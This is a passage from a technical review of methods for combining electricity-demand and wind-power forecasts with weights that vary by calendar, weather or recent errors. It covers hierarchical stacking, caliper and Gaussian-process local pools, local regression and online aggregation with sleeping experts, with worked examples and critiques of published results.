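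The theorem also assumes that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and demand series violate both conditions. In practice, the weak point is cross-validation. If the analyst leaves out demand at 14:00 but keeps 13:30 and 14:30, a flexible component can estimate the missing value almost exactly from its neighbours. It will then get too much weight for a day-ahead forecast, where those neighbours aren't available. Leaving out whole weeks, or forecasting only forwards in time, fixes this, but the theorem doesn't cover either procedure.

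The simulations used 300 training observations each. Covariate-dependent stacking clearly beat stacking with fixed weights in three of the six set-ups, and the two were about equal in the other three. In two of the ties, one component was the best almost everywhere and the estimated weights were nearly constant, so the added flexibility did no visible harm where it wasn't needed.

Their real-data test is large. They combined three models of land prices around Tokyo, with weights that depended on location and date, using 186,149 observations up to September 2022 to forecast 8,768 prices in the following quarter. The mean absolute percentage errors were:

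| Forecast | Error |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 19.6% |
| Equal weights | 18.3% |
| Fixed stacking weights | 17.2% |
| Covariate-dependent weights | 16.5% |

Combining the models with fixed weights gave an error 2.4 percentage points lower than that of the best single model, and letting the weights vary lowered it by another 0.7 points. This is more useful evidence on conditional weights than the Irish study because it includes a comparison with fixed stacking. However, it covers only a single quarter, and differences between neighbourhoods are more lasting than differences between weekdays such as Tuesday and Wednesday.

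### Hierarchical stacking and rare categories

The methods so far restrain the weights with a penalty. Yao and colleagues aim at the same thing with a full Bayesian model, which is particularly useful for categories with few observations. They call the two extremes complete pooling, which gives all categories the same weights, and no pooling, which estimates the weights of each category from its own data alone. Their Bayesian hierarchical stacking falls in between and is a form of partial pooling. The softmax score of component $k$ in category $j$ follows

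$$\alpha_{jk} \sim \text{normal}(\mu_k, \sigma_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the component's average score and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the scores between categories. A $\sigma_k$ of zero gives complete pooling and an infinite one gives no pooling. The model estimates $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ from the data along with the scores.

A simplified example shows the effect on weekdays and holidays. An operator has three years of data and two models. Model B's score is fixed at zero. Model A's average score is 0.4, which gives it a weight of 0.60, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. Suppose the estimate of A's score in a category from $n$ days of data has a standard error of $4/\sqrt{n}$. If all the distributions are normal, A's score in that category moves from the average toward the category's own estimate by a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + 16/n)$ of the difference.

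| Type of day | Days | Weight on A, own data only | Fraction of difference kept | Weight on A, partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 156 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Other public holidays | 30 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Christmas Day | 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

The Tuesday weight barely changes. Three Christmases provide almost no information about A, so its Christmas weight ends up close to the average of 0.60, even though a fit to those three days alone would give A almost no weight. The fraction has the same form as the best amount of shrinkage derived earlier, $G/(G+C)$, with real variation between categories replacing the gain $G$ and sampling error replacing the cost $C$.

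The result for Christmas also shows a weakness of the basic version. The prior pulls Christmas Day towards the average of all days, although it surely has more in common with other holidays than with an ordinary Tuesday. Yao and colleagues offer two refinements that would help. The first gives each group of variables its own $\sigma$. If holidays had a $\sigma$ of 1.5, the other public holidays would keep 81% of their difference and A's weight on them would be 0.23. The second lets the scores of similar categories be correlated. They used it for demographically similar US states, and an operator could do the same for Christmas, other holidays and Sundays.

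They draw many samples from the joint distribution of scores, averages and standard deviations by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method, and average the weights over the samples. The density is infinite where all categories have identical scores and $\sigma_k$ is zero, so searching for the most probable values, as a penalized fit does, would always end in complete pooling. Sampling takes more computing than least squares, but it leaves no penalty to tune by hand.

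For continuous variables, they add terms to the score as in additive stacking. They recommend replacing each variable with two, one for how far it is above its median and one for how far below. With a median temperature of 12 °C, the score gets one slope for warm days and another for cold ones, so a component can lose weight in both heat waves and cold snaps, which a single smooth transition doesn't allow. They found that a sum of such terms and category effects, with no interactions, was often adequate. They warn against using many variables, because there is usually only one outcome at any exact combination of hour and temperature, and if the weights are flexible enough, the best fit puts all the weight on whichever model happened to be closest each time.

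For time series, they replace the leave-one-out densities with one-step-ahead densities, so that each model forecasts only from earlier data. They also suggest giving recent observations more influence if the relationships are changing. Conditional weights in general have a further advantage when the mix of conditions changes. A fixed weight depends on the mix in the training data, so one estimated over mild years may be wrong for a hot one. Weights estimated for each temperature need no adjustment when hot days become more common, as long as demand on those days still behaves as it did.

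Their tests include stacking with fixed weights. In one test, they combined five models of whether Bangladeshi households with arsenic in their wells were interested in switching to a neighbour's well. They fitted the weights on 2,000 households and repeated the test over 50 random splits. Hierarchical stacking had the best average log score and the smallest calibration error. Without pooling, nearly all the weights were zero or one, and the 7% of respondents with at least a high-school education got very different weights from everyone else. That difference was mostly due to chance variation in a small group, and partial pooling removed most of it.

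In the other test, which is closer to forecasting, Yao and colleagues combined eight models of opinion polls for the 2016 US presidential election. They let the weights differ between states and forecast one week ahead using weights fitted to the previous four weeks. Hierarchical stacking was the most accurate overall, followed by fixed weights and then by separate weights for each state. Its lead was largest early in the year, when polls were scarce, and shrank as the eight models became more alike. In the states with the fewest polls it only matched fixed weights, which is about the best one can expect when a state's weights must be estimated almost entirely from other states' data.

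*Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) applied the method to stars, using scores that are linear in standardized measurements.

### Checking the gain before using the weights

None of these penalties guarantees that flexible weights will beat fixed ones on a particular data set. *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) examines how well a forecaster can tell in advance whether they will. Zhou and Lin studied 12 cases in which models trained on one population had to predict another, such as a later period or a different place. In each case they combined five models, divided the inputs into eight regions and estimated non-negative weights for each region from 205 labelled observations.

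They check the gain by cross-validation, fitting fixed and regional weights on four fifths of the 205 observations, comparing the two on the remaining fifth, and averaging over many such splits. The rank correlation between this estimate and the gain on separate test data was 0.98 across the 12 cases, but fell to 0.83 when four more cases were added. When they measured the gain on the observations used to fit the weights, the correlation was only 0.36, because extra weights always improve the fit to those observations. The amount of disagreement between the models had a correlation of 0.02 with the gain on test data. This agrees with the earlier formula, in which disagreement produces no gain unless the best weight also varies.

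The check worked much less well for covariate-dependent stacking, because much of that method's advantage over constrained fixed weights came from its freedom to shift and rescale the forecasts. A fixed combination with unrestricted weights and a constant has the same freedom, and the estimated regional gain had almost no relation to how much covariate-dependent stacking improved on that stronger benchmark. A study that gives only the conditional weights this freedom will attribute to the calendar or the weather an improvement that a constant term could have produced.

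Zhou and Lin also tested a cautious rule that uses fixed weights unless a flexible alternative is better on held-out data by more than the statistical uncertainty. In 12 new runs, the rule switched to flexible weights twice, and the squared error fell by 11% and 16%. In another run, it kept the fixed weights over a flexible combination whose squared error was more than 30 times theirs.

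## How can weights be taken from similar past days?

The methods in the previous section fit a single weight function to all the past data and use it to calculate tomorrow's weights. A forecaster can instead find past days similar to tomorrow, check which component forecasts did well on them, and give those forecasts more weight. This requires no assumptions about the shape of the weight curves or whether the effects of temperature and holidays add together, but it does require enough days that are truly similar.

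Demand forecasters have long used similar days more directly, by basing the forecast on demand on those days or by fitting a model only to them. *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (2026) uses them to correct a finished forecast. It looks up past cases with similar recent demand and similar weather ahead, and combines the demand that followed. To set combination weights, forecasters instead use how accurate each component was on the similar days.

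### The caliper method

Oelrich, Villani and Ankargren (2021), in *Local prediction pools*, proposed a simple version, the caliper method, for component forecasts that are whole distributions.

1. Choose the variables and standardise them, so that a difference in temperature is comparable with a difference in wind speed.
2. Find all past forecasts whose conditions lie within a set distance $\rho$, the caliper width, of tomorrow's conditions $z$. Call their number $n(z)$.
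3. Average each component's log scores over these cases to get $\bar L_k(z)$.
4. Pass the results through a softmax:

$$w_k(z) = \frac{e^{\,n(z)\,\bar L_k(z)}}{\sum_j e^{\,n(z)\,\bar L_j(z)}} .$$

Multiplying the average by $n(z)$ turns it back into a total, so the weights differ more when there are more similar days. If there are no similar days, all the scores are zero and the components get equal weights.

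Suppose an operator has two models, and tomorrow will be an ordinary day at 2 °C. Daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 °C, and 3% of days are holidays. The records hold six earlier days, with distances in standard deviations:

| Day | Temperature | Holiday | Distance from tomorrow | Log score, A | Log score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 °C | No | 0.13 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 4 °C | No | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
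| 3 | −1 °C | No | 0.38 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 9 °C | No | 0.88 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 18 °C | No | 2.00 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 3 °C | Yes | 5.86 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

A caliper width of 0.5 includes only the first three days. The totals are −0.6 for A and −2.2 for B, which gives A a weight of 0.83. A width of 1 adds the fourth day and lowers A's weight to 0.57. A width of 6 includes every day and lowers A's weight to 0.04.

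The holiday is so far away because a flag that equals one on 3% of days has a standard deviation of only 0.17. Standardising therefore puts holidays and ordinary days as far apart as two days whose temperatures differ by 47 °C. Any reasonable width keeps the two groups separate, so a forecaster who wants Sundays to count as partly similar to holidays has to rescale the flag by hand.

If tomorrow were a holiday at 2 °C, a width of 0.5 would leave only day 6 as a similar day, and A's weight would be 0.11. The fallback to equal weights gives little protection when there is only one similar day, because one bad forecast can move the weights a long way. For a holiday at 25 °C, there would be no similar days, and each model would get a weight of 0.5.

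An alternative is to use the $k$ nearest days, however far away they are. With $k = 3$, the weights for a holiday at 2 °C would come from one holiday and two ordinary days, and the operator would get no warning that the ordinary days were irrelevant. In common conditions, the same rule would use only three days even if hundreds were close by. Oelrich and colleagues give avoiding these two problems as the main advantages of a fixed distance.

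### Choosing the distance

A narrow caliper leaves few similar days, so the estimated accuracy is noisy, while a wide one averages over more days but includes conditions in which the models perform differently. Oelrich and colleagues illustrate the second problem with two simulated models that each omit one of the two variables that affect the outcome. When the first variable is two standard deviations from its mean, the model without it forecasts badly, but widening the caliper overstates that model's accuracy because most of the extra cases come from less extreme conditions, which are more common. An operator who widens the search for days like a severe cold snap will have the same problem.

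The width also affects how strongly the method favours the better model. Suppose one model's log score is 0.02 higher on average, so it typically gives the outcome about 2% more density. With 10 similar days its weight is 0.55, but with 200 it is 0.98. If the two models are equally good, the difference between their total log scores still drifts at random, and with enough days one model gets nearly all the weight. The width that gives the best forecasts may therefore depend little on how quickly accuracy changes with the weather.

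To separate the two effects, Oelrich and colleagues also tried replacing $n(z)$ with a constant $\tau$. Setting $\tau$ to zero gives equal weights, and setting it very large selects the single best component. At each date they chose the width, or the width and $\tau$ together, that would have given the best forecasts up to then.

In a test on US interest rates, growth and inflation, this search was unstable. The chosen $\tau$ was at the top of its range, 1,000, in most quarters, and the chosen width for interest rates jumped from 0.9 to 4.8 between one quarter and the next. The extra parameter slightly improved the growth forecasts but made the other two worse. With $n(z)$ left in place, the caliper method did much better than fixed optimised weights on inflation, with a total log score of −16.1 over 37 quarters compared with −23.3. The fixed optimised weights went almost entirely to the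 model with the best overall record and did worse than equal weights, which scored −20.4. For interest rates and growth, the caliper and fixed-weight methods scored within a point of each other.

### The bike-rental study

Their other test is closer to electricity demand. They forecast the number of bikes rented each day in Washington in 2011 and 2012, using the regression, the tree-based model and the time-series model from the earlier Christmas Day example. The weights depended on humidity, wind speed, temperature and a flag for family holidays. They first fitted the models to 200 days, used forecasts for the next 200 to calculate the first log scores, and tested the method on the last 330. They updated the models and weights daily.

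Oelrich and colleagues also combined the idea of similar days with ordinary optimised weights. For each new forecast, they chose the weights that would have maximized the log score of the mixture on the similar days alone. They call the result a local optimised pool. Oelrich and Villani later ran all the methods again and added one based on Gaussian processes. The total log scores were:

| Combination | First study | Later run |
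|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 93.2 | 98.7 |
| Fixed optimised weights | 123.1 | 130.2 |
| Caliper method | 125.8 | 133.7 |
| Gaussian processes | – | 136.4 |
| Weights optimised on similar days | 137.8 | 145.3 |

In the first study, optimising weights on similar days beat fixed optimised weights by 14.7 points over 330 days. This means that the combination typically gave each day's outcome about 4.6% more probability density. The fixed weights did about as well at first, and the methods based on similar days pulled ahead only as the record of past forecasts grew.

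The caliper method beat fixed weights by only 2.7 points. It would gain that much from a single day on which it gave the outcome 15 times as much density as fixed weights did.

One likely reason the caliper method did worse than the local optimised pool is that it scores each model alone and ignores how well the models complement each other. Suppose that on half of the similar days model A gives the outcome a density of 1.0 and model B gives 0.1, and on the other half A gives 0.1 and B gives 0.9. After 40 such days, the caliper method gives A a weight of 0.89 because A's total score is slightly higher. The best mixture is almost even, with a weight of 0.51 on A.

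In the later run, the best single model scored 45.1. Averaging the three models added 54 points, optimising the fixed weights added another 32, and letting the weights depend on similar days added 15 more, the smallest of the three gains.

The study probably overstates the benefit of the conditional weights, for two reasons. First, the component models had no variable for family holidays, so some of the gain may come from this new information rather than from the weighting. Second, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013) data set pairs the rentals with the weather at the time, so the weights apparently used observed weather instead of forecasts.

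Equal weights are also a poor fallback here, since they did much worse than fixed optimised weights. A sensible change would be to fall back on the fixed weights, as partial pooling in effect does for rare categories.

### Gaussian processes for local accuracy

With the caliper method, a day just inside the limit counts fully and a day just outside counts for nothing, so the estimated accuracy jumps as conditions change. Oelrich and Villani replaced it with a Gaussian process, a model of an unknown smooth function that also states how uncertain the function is at each point. The function here is a component's expected accuracy. Before seeing any data, the correlation between its values at two points $z$ and $z'$ is

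$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(z_j - z'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\Big).$$

The method estimates a separate length scale $\ell_j$ for each variable from the data. With a length scale of one standard deviation, two days whose temperatures differ by half a standard deviation have a correlation of 0.88, and two days whose temperatures differ by two standard deviations have a correlation of 0.14. A very long length scale makes a variable almost irrelevant. In the bike data, the family-holiday flag and temperature had the clearest effects on accuracy.

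Log scores don't suit a standard Gaussian process, because an occasional terrible forecast gives them a long tail. For a normal forecast distribution, the log score is a known number minus a multiple of the squared error. Oelrich and Villani take the cube root of the subtracted term, which makes it roughly normal with a roughly constant variance. This makes the calculation much faster, because the software no longer has to sample the function's value at every past observation.

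The weights then come from the probability that each component is the most accurate one under tomorrow's conditions. Using these probabilities directly made the weights too even and gave a total log score of only 107.1. Oelrich and Villani therefore multiply the probabilities by a constant, chosen from past performance, and apply a softmax. The constant settled at about 5, which turns probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 into weights of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02. This version achieved the score of 136.4 in the table. It performed poorly early on, when it had little data, and its final score was still well below that of the weights optimised on similar days.

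The first version models each component's accuracy separately, although forecasts of the same quantity tend to do well or badly on the same days. *Joint estimation of the predictive ability of experts using a multi-output Gaussian process* (Oelrich and Villani, 2024) models the accuracies together. If two components' accuracies are strongly correlated, we can be fairly certain of even a small difference between them, so the better component should get more weight.

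In simulations with 100 observations per component, the joint model estimated accuracy better than separate models when the components were correlated (average log score 1.33 compared with 1.17) and slightly worse when they weren't (1.11 compared with 1.14). On the bike data, it raised the total log score from 107.1 to 115.9 when the probabilities served directly as weights. With the tuned constant, it scored 131.7 and the separate models scored 136.4, but a few days near the end of the test account for almost all of the gap. The tuned constant had apparently already made up for the correlation missing from the separate models.

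### Local regression and wind power

For single-number forecasts, local regression does much the same job as optimising the weights on similar days. To find the weight at conditions $z$, the forecaster chooses $a$ and $w$ to minimize

$$\sum_i K\!\left(\frac{\lVert z_i - z\rVert}{h}\right)\big[\,y_i - f_{2i} - a - w\,(f_{1i} - f_{2i})\,\big]^2,$$

where $K$ falls smoothly to zero as the distance grows and $h$ plays the part of the caliper width. The constant $a$ absorbs bias. The forecaster repeats the regression for each new $z$, so the weights trace out a smooth curve without a formula for its shape.

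Letting $w$ have a slope within the neighbourhood helps with extreme weather. Suppose the best weight on forecast 1 is 0.30 at −6 °C and rises by 0.02 per degree, and that the similar days for a −6 °C forecast average −3 °C. The estimate will be about 0.36 without a slope. Adding the slope makes it right on average, though noisier.

Thordarson, Madsen and colleagues (2010), in *Conditional weighted combination of wind power forecasts*, used local regression to combine pairs of forecasts for a wind farm over ten months. The restricted weights varied with the forecast air density and turbulent kinetic energy, a measure of gustiness. They report that these weights beat fixed least-squares weights at almost all horizons, especially the longer ones.

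*Improved Wind Power Prediction* (Madsen, Møller and colleagues, 2007), an earlier project report on the same approach, measured the gain at the Klim wind farm in Denmark. The data were 7,272 hourly values from February to December 2003, from forecasts issued at midnight for the next 24 hours. Conditional weights lowered the RMSE by about 1% on average compared with fixed weights, and by nearly 2% when the shortest horizons were excluded. Combining three forecasts at this farm had lowered the error by about 9% compared with the best single forecast.

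Even the 1% is doubtful, because Madsen and colleagues measured it on the data they had used to fit the weights. Each horizon has only about 303 observations. If each horizon had its own weights, a curve with the flexibility of six extra parameters would lower the RMSE on those data by about 1% even if the best weights never changed.

Error-driven weights were also clearly better at short horizons and at least competitive at longer ones. Thordarson (2007), in *Optimal combined wind power forecasts using exogeneous variables*, a master's thesis on the same farm, concluded that weather-based weights did not outperform error-driven ones. The favourable 2010 result therefore comes from a comparison with fixed weights rather than with error-driven weights, the strongest alternative.

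The study concerns wind power, not electricity demand. Wind doesn't depend on weekdays or holidays, so the study provides no evidence on calendar-based weights. It shows that the best weights can vary with the weather, but not that varying them would help an operator forecast demand.

### Why similar days run out

Each new variable is another respect in which two days can differ. Suppose an operator has three years of daily records, the variables are independent and normally distributed, and tomorrow is average in every respect. With a caliper width of 0.5 standard deviations, the expected number of similar days is:

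| Variables | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar days | 419 | 129 | 34 | 8 | 2 | 0.3 |

These counts are for the best cases. With temperature as the only variable, a day two standard deviations colder than average has about 66 similar days, compared with about 419 for a day of average temperature.

Widening the caliper brings the number of days back up, but those days are less similar. To find 34 days with six variables, the operator would need a width of 1.16 standard deviations, which allows two days to differ by 9 °C if they match in everything else. Oelrich and colleagues faced this problem in their economic test, and used four of their eight candidate variables because they had only about 150 past forecasts.

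Meteorologists face an extreme form of this problem when they look for past weather maps that match the current one. Over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere, finding a match to within measurement error would take around $10^{30}$ years of records. Good matches become possible over small areas, or when two or three broad patterns describe the weather. Using fewer variables also works for combination weights. For example, a moving average of temperature can replace the separate temperatures of the last three days.

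Correlation between the variables also helps, because days then cluster in fewer kinds of conditions. Estimated length scales can reduce the influence of irrelevant variables, though identifying those variables requires data.

Hourly records don't solve the shortage of similar days, because errors in neighbouring hours are closely related. Older days may also be a poor guide if the component models have changed. Adding the date to the variables used to judge similarity would favour recent days but leave fewer similar ones.

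## How can the weights be updated as new data arrive?

The methods so far estimate weights from a stored record of forecasts and outcomes. Online aggregation instead adjusts the current weights after each new outcome. The most common version multiplies every weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the forecast's loss, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{j,t}}} .$$

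Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss of component forecast $i$ in period $t$, such as its absolute or squared error, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights react. The weights are computed from forecast errors and don't use the calendar or the weather unless the forecaster adds them.

Suppose an operator starts with equal weights on two forecasts, measures loss by absolute error and sets $\eta$ to 0.5 per 1,000 MW. Three rounds might go as follows, in MW:

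| Round | Weight on A | Forecast A | Forecast B | Combined | Demand | Loss, A | Loss, B | Loss, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 52,000 | 54,000 | 53,000 | 51,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 50,000 | 51,000 | 50,269 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,731 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 48,000 | 50,000 | 48,755 | 47,500 | 500 | 2,500 | 1,255 |

In the first round, A's error is 2,000 MW smaller than B's, so the ratio of B's weight to A's falls from 1 to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. B does better in the second round and recovers some weight.

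Regret is the combination's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. The combination's total loss was 4,986 MW, compared with 3,500 MW for A and 6,500 MW for B. No fixed mixture of the two would have had a lower loss than A alone, so the regret is 1,486 MW.

*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, by Devaine, Gaillard, Goude and Stoltz, gives an upper limit on the regret relative to the best single forecast. With $M$ component forecasts, $T$ periods and losses that never differ by more than $L$ between forecasts, the regret is at most

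$$\frac{\ln M}{\eta} + \frac{\eta L^2 T}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad L\sqrt{2T\ln M}$$

with the best choice of $\eta$. A low learning rate makes the first term large, because the weights take a long time to leave a bad forecast, and a high one makes the second term large, because they overreact. In the example the limit is about 4,400 MW, three times the actual regret. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, so it needs no assumption that errors are independent. Since it grows only with the square root of $T$, the average regret per period shrinks towards zero.

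A mixture of forecasts often beats the best single forecast. To compete with the best fixed weights, forecasters replace each component's loss in the update with the slope of the combination's loss multiplied by that component's forecast. In this gradient version, lower forecasts gain weight when the combination was too high, even if they were less accurate. Suppose demand is 53,000 MW, the combination is 53,500 MW, and two of the components are 54,000 MW and 50,000 MW. The basic update favours the higher forecast, which missed by 1,000 MW rather than 3,000 MW. The gradient version favours the lower one, because giving it more weight would have brought the combination down.

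### A separate copy for each condition

The simplest way to add side information is to run a separate copy of the algorithm for each condition, such as each hour or type of day. A copy for Sundays, for example, uses and updates its weights only on Sundays.

If condition $c$ covers $T_c$ of the $T$ periods and there are $k$ conditions, adding up the limits for the separate copies gives

$$\sum_{c=1}^{k} L\sqrt{2T_c \ln M} \;\le\; L\sqrt{2kT\ln M} .$$

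The sum of the square roots is largest when the conditions are equally common. Each $T_c$ is then $T/k$, and the sum is $k\sqrt{T/k} = \sqrt{kT}$. So a bound of order $\sqrt{T\ln M}$ becomes one of order $\sqrt{kT\ln M}$.

In return, the benchmark becomes harder to beat, since it may now use a different forecast in each condition. The separate copies have the better guarantee if this lowers the benchmark's average loss by more than $(\sqrt{k}-1)\,L\sqrt{2\ln M/T}$. With six forecasts and a year of hourly data, that is 0.8% of $L$ for two conditions and 12% for 48. These figures show how the limit on regret grows with the number of conditions, but actual regret is usually far below that limit.

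A rare condition adds less to the total limit than a common one. Using one copy for holidays, which make up 3% of days, and another for all other days raises the total limit by 16%, compared with 41% for two equally common conditions. But the average limit on a holiday is 5.8 times what it would be with a single copy for all days, because few outcomes are available to update the holiday weights.

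### Forecasts that are active only in some conditions

The other approach puts the conditions into the component forecasts. A specialised expert, also called a sleeping expert, issues a forecast only in the conditions it was built for. Let $E_t$ be the set of forecasts active in period $t$. The combination uses their stored weights, rescaled to sum to one. After the outcome, each active forecast's stored weight becomes

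$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}\;\frac{\sum_{j\in E_t} w_{j,t}}{\sum_{j\in E_t} w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{j,t}}},$$

and the inactive ones keep theirs. The fraction at the end keeps the total weight of the active forecasts unchanged.

Suppose the stored weights are 0.5 for model A, 0.3 for model B and 0.2 for a holiday model. On an ordinary day the holiday model is inactive, so A gets 0.625 and B gets 0.375. If the losses multiply A's weight by 0.4 and B's by 0.8, and the results are rescaled to sum to 0.8 as before, the new stored weights are 0.36 and 0.44. The holiday model keeps its 0.2, so its weight depends only on its performance on earlier holidays. The regret bound is again of order $\sqrt{T\ln M}$, but the comparison with each forecast counts only the periods when that forecast was active.

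This needs less data than separate copies, because the weights of A and B carry over from one kind of day to another. The drawback is that A's weight cannot rise relative to B's just because the day is a holiday.

Devaine and colleagues tested such rules on a Slovak and a French data set. For the Slovak set, they combined 35 forecasts, built by unknown methods, and report results for demand between 11:00 and 12:00 on 1,095 days from 2005 to 2007. The French set has the 24 forecasts described earlier, which EDF's researchers fitted to data up to August 2007. The test covers 320 days in the following year, with forecasts issued at noon for the next 48 half-hours.

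They also tried fixed share, which redistributes a small part of the total weight equally among the active forecasts after each update. With two active forecasts and a share of 5%, neither weight can fall below 2.5%, so a forecast that has done badly for months can recover quickly. The RMSE figures, in MW, were:

| Combination | Slovakia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the active forecasts | 31.1 | 724 |
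| Best single forecast, in hindsight | 30.4 | 782 |
| Best fixed weights, in hindsight | 29.2 | 683 |
| Exponential weights, gradient version | 28.4 | 640 |
| The same with fixed share | 28.5 | 623 |

The two hindsight figures mostly cover periods when the chosen forecasts were active, so they are only roughly comparable with the other rows. On the French data, fixed share beat the best fixed weights by about 9%. The paper's table gives 683 MW for those weights, but its text gives 696 MW, which would make the gain 10%. The conclusion states a gain of about 15%, but only parameters chosen in hindsight come close to that.

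The theoretically best learning rates worked badly. On the French data, they were so low that the weights hardly moved from a simple average. The results above come from running the algorithm with many learning rates in parallel and using, at each step, the one with the lowest total loss so far.

These results provide little evidence about the value of the calendar, because every row of the table uses the same rules about which forecasts are active. The French test also leaves out public holidays, the days next to them and the two weeks around Christmas and New Year.

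### Graded confidence

An on-off rule makes the weights jump when a forecast becomes active or inactive. *Online Aggregation of Unbounded Losses Using Shifting Experts with Confidence* (V'yugin and Trunov, 2018) instead gives each forecast a confidence $p_i$ between zero and one and combines the forecasts with weights proportional to $p_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the forecast's stored weight. If a night model and a morning model have stored weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their confidences at six in the morning are 0.25 and 0.75, their weights in the combination are 0.33 and 0.67.

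The update multiplies each stored weight by $e^{-\eta p_i(\ell_i - a)}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_i$ is the confidence in forecast $i$, $\ell_i$ is that forecast's loss, and $a$ is the loss of the combined forecast. It then rescales the weights. The outcome therefore has little effect on the weight of a forecast with low confidence. The full algorithm also sets its own learning rate and includes fixed share.

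V'yugin and Trunov tested it by forecasting hourly demand one hour ahead in one zone from the GEFCom2012 forecasting competition. They built 32 regressions, one for each combination of four seasons, four times of day and two types of day. They also built one regression for each season and a random forest that was always active. Each regression had a confidence of one within its own part of the calendar, and this fell linearly to zero on either side.

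Graded confidence gave a lower mean absolute error (MAE) than on-off activity, and both beat the random forest. The paper plots these differences as curves but gives no error figures. It has no test in which all 37 forecasts were always active, so the benefit of specialising them is unclear. The confidence levels also determined which data each regression was fitted to, so the gain from graded confidence may come partly from different component forecasts rather than from smoother weights.

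### The post-COVID competition

In early 2021, a competition tested how well forecasters could predict electricity demand disrupted by the pandemic. Each day for 30 days, entrants forecast the next day's hourly demand in an undisclosed place where demand averaged about 1,100 MW. They had demand data up to 8 a.m., and the organisers scored them on mean absolute error (MAE).

The third-placed entry used a method that Ziel (2022) describes in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting in IEEE DataPort Competition*. Bernstein online aggregation is an exponential update that also takes into account how erratic a forecast's advantage is. Let $r$ be the amount by which a forecast beat the combination in one round, measured with the gradient version of the loss. Apart from a correction for very bad rounds, the round adds

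$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,(1-\eta r)$$

to the forecast's score, and the weight grows exponentially with $\eta$ times the total score. With $\eta = 0.1$, a forecast that beats the combination by 1 in each of two rounds scores 0.9. One that wins by 4 and then loses by 2 has the same total advantage but scores zero. Each forecast also has its own learning rate, which falls as its squared differences from the combination accumulate. For absolute error, this version has better theoretical guarantees than the ordinary exponential update.

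Ziel ran the algorithm separately for each hour of the day and then smoothed the weights across the 24 hours. A smoothing parameter of zero leaves each hour with its own weights, and a very large one gives all hours the same weights. Each day he used the value that had worked best recently, with an effective memory of about 100 days. The chosen values were high at first, when there was little evidence that the hours differed. This is similar to partial pooling, with the amount of pooling updated daily.

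Models fitted to only a few months of data got more weight at 23:00 than at midnight. The difference may be due to the forecast horizon rather than the time of day, because the midnight forecast was made 17 hours ahead and the 23:00 forecast 40 hours ahead.

The final combination used five models and had an MAE of just under 12 MW, about 4% better than the best of them alone. Ziel doesn't report test errors for constant weights or for unsmoothed hourly weights, so the contribution of the smoothing is unknown.

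The winning entry, which de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) describe in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, put most of the adaptation into the component forecasts. In a state-space model, the coefficients drift over time:

$$y_t = \theta_t^{\top} x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

The vector $x_t$ holds the effects of variables such as temperature, the weekday and last week's demand. After each outcome, a Kalman filter revises the estimate of $\theta_t$, and revises it faster if the forecaster assumes a larger drift. During a lockdown, the filter can therefore adjust the effect of a working day within the model, whereas updating combination weights can only change how much each model counts.

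On the competition's test days, adapting the coefficients of a linear regression in this way halved its MAE, from 22.8 to 11.2 MW. De Vilmarest and Goude then combined 28 versions of four models by online aggregation, with separate weights for each hour, and got an MAE of 10.9 MW, 3% lower than that of the adapted regression.

The competition doesn't show that this approach is better than Ziel's. The organisers found no significant difference between the top three entries, and the two teams used different component models.

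### Can fast adaptation replace the calendar?

Recent errors substitute better for side information when a condition lasts long compared with the delay before outcomes arrive. Suppose model A is always better from Monday to Friday and model B is always better at weekends. An operator who always uses A picks the better model on five days out of seven. An operator who uses whichever model was better the day before also picks correctly on five days, but is wrong on Saturday and Monday, when the better model changes.

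Suppose forecast A is better on working days and forecast B is better at weekends. A day-ahead forecast for Saturday, issued on Friday morning, can only use complete results up to Thursday. Choosing whichever forecast did better on the latest day with complete results therefore picks the worse one from Saturday to Tuesday and the better one on only three days. Exponential weights don't solve the problem, because if the daily advantage is always the same size, A gains more during the week than it loses at the weekend and its weight approaches one. Separate sets of weights for working days and weekends would eventually favour the better forecast on all seven days.

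Fast adaptation works better for conditions that last. In a ten-day cold spell, the same operator would be wrong on the first two days, right on the next eight, and wrong again on the first two mild days. Over a whole season, a two-day delay hardly matters.

In the French test, fixed share clearly beat the best fixed weights from noon to nine in the evening, soon after the noon update. It was slightly worse from six in the morning to noon, when its information was oldest. The age of the information may explain this pattern, but demand also differs between these hours.

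Devaine and colleagues also compared the two approaches in hindsight on the Slovak data. The best weights for each of the 74 sets of forecasts active together gave an RMSE of 24.5 MW, and switching between single forecasts at the 50 best moments gave 23.1 MW. They took this as a sign that changes over time matter more, but the comparison is weak because the first method has only about 15 days for each set of weights and the second chooses its switching dates after seeing the outcomes. No rule they could run in real time came near either figure.

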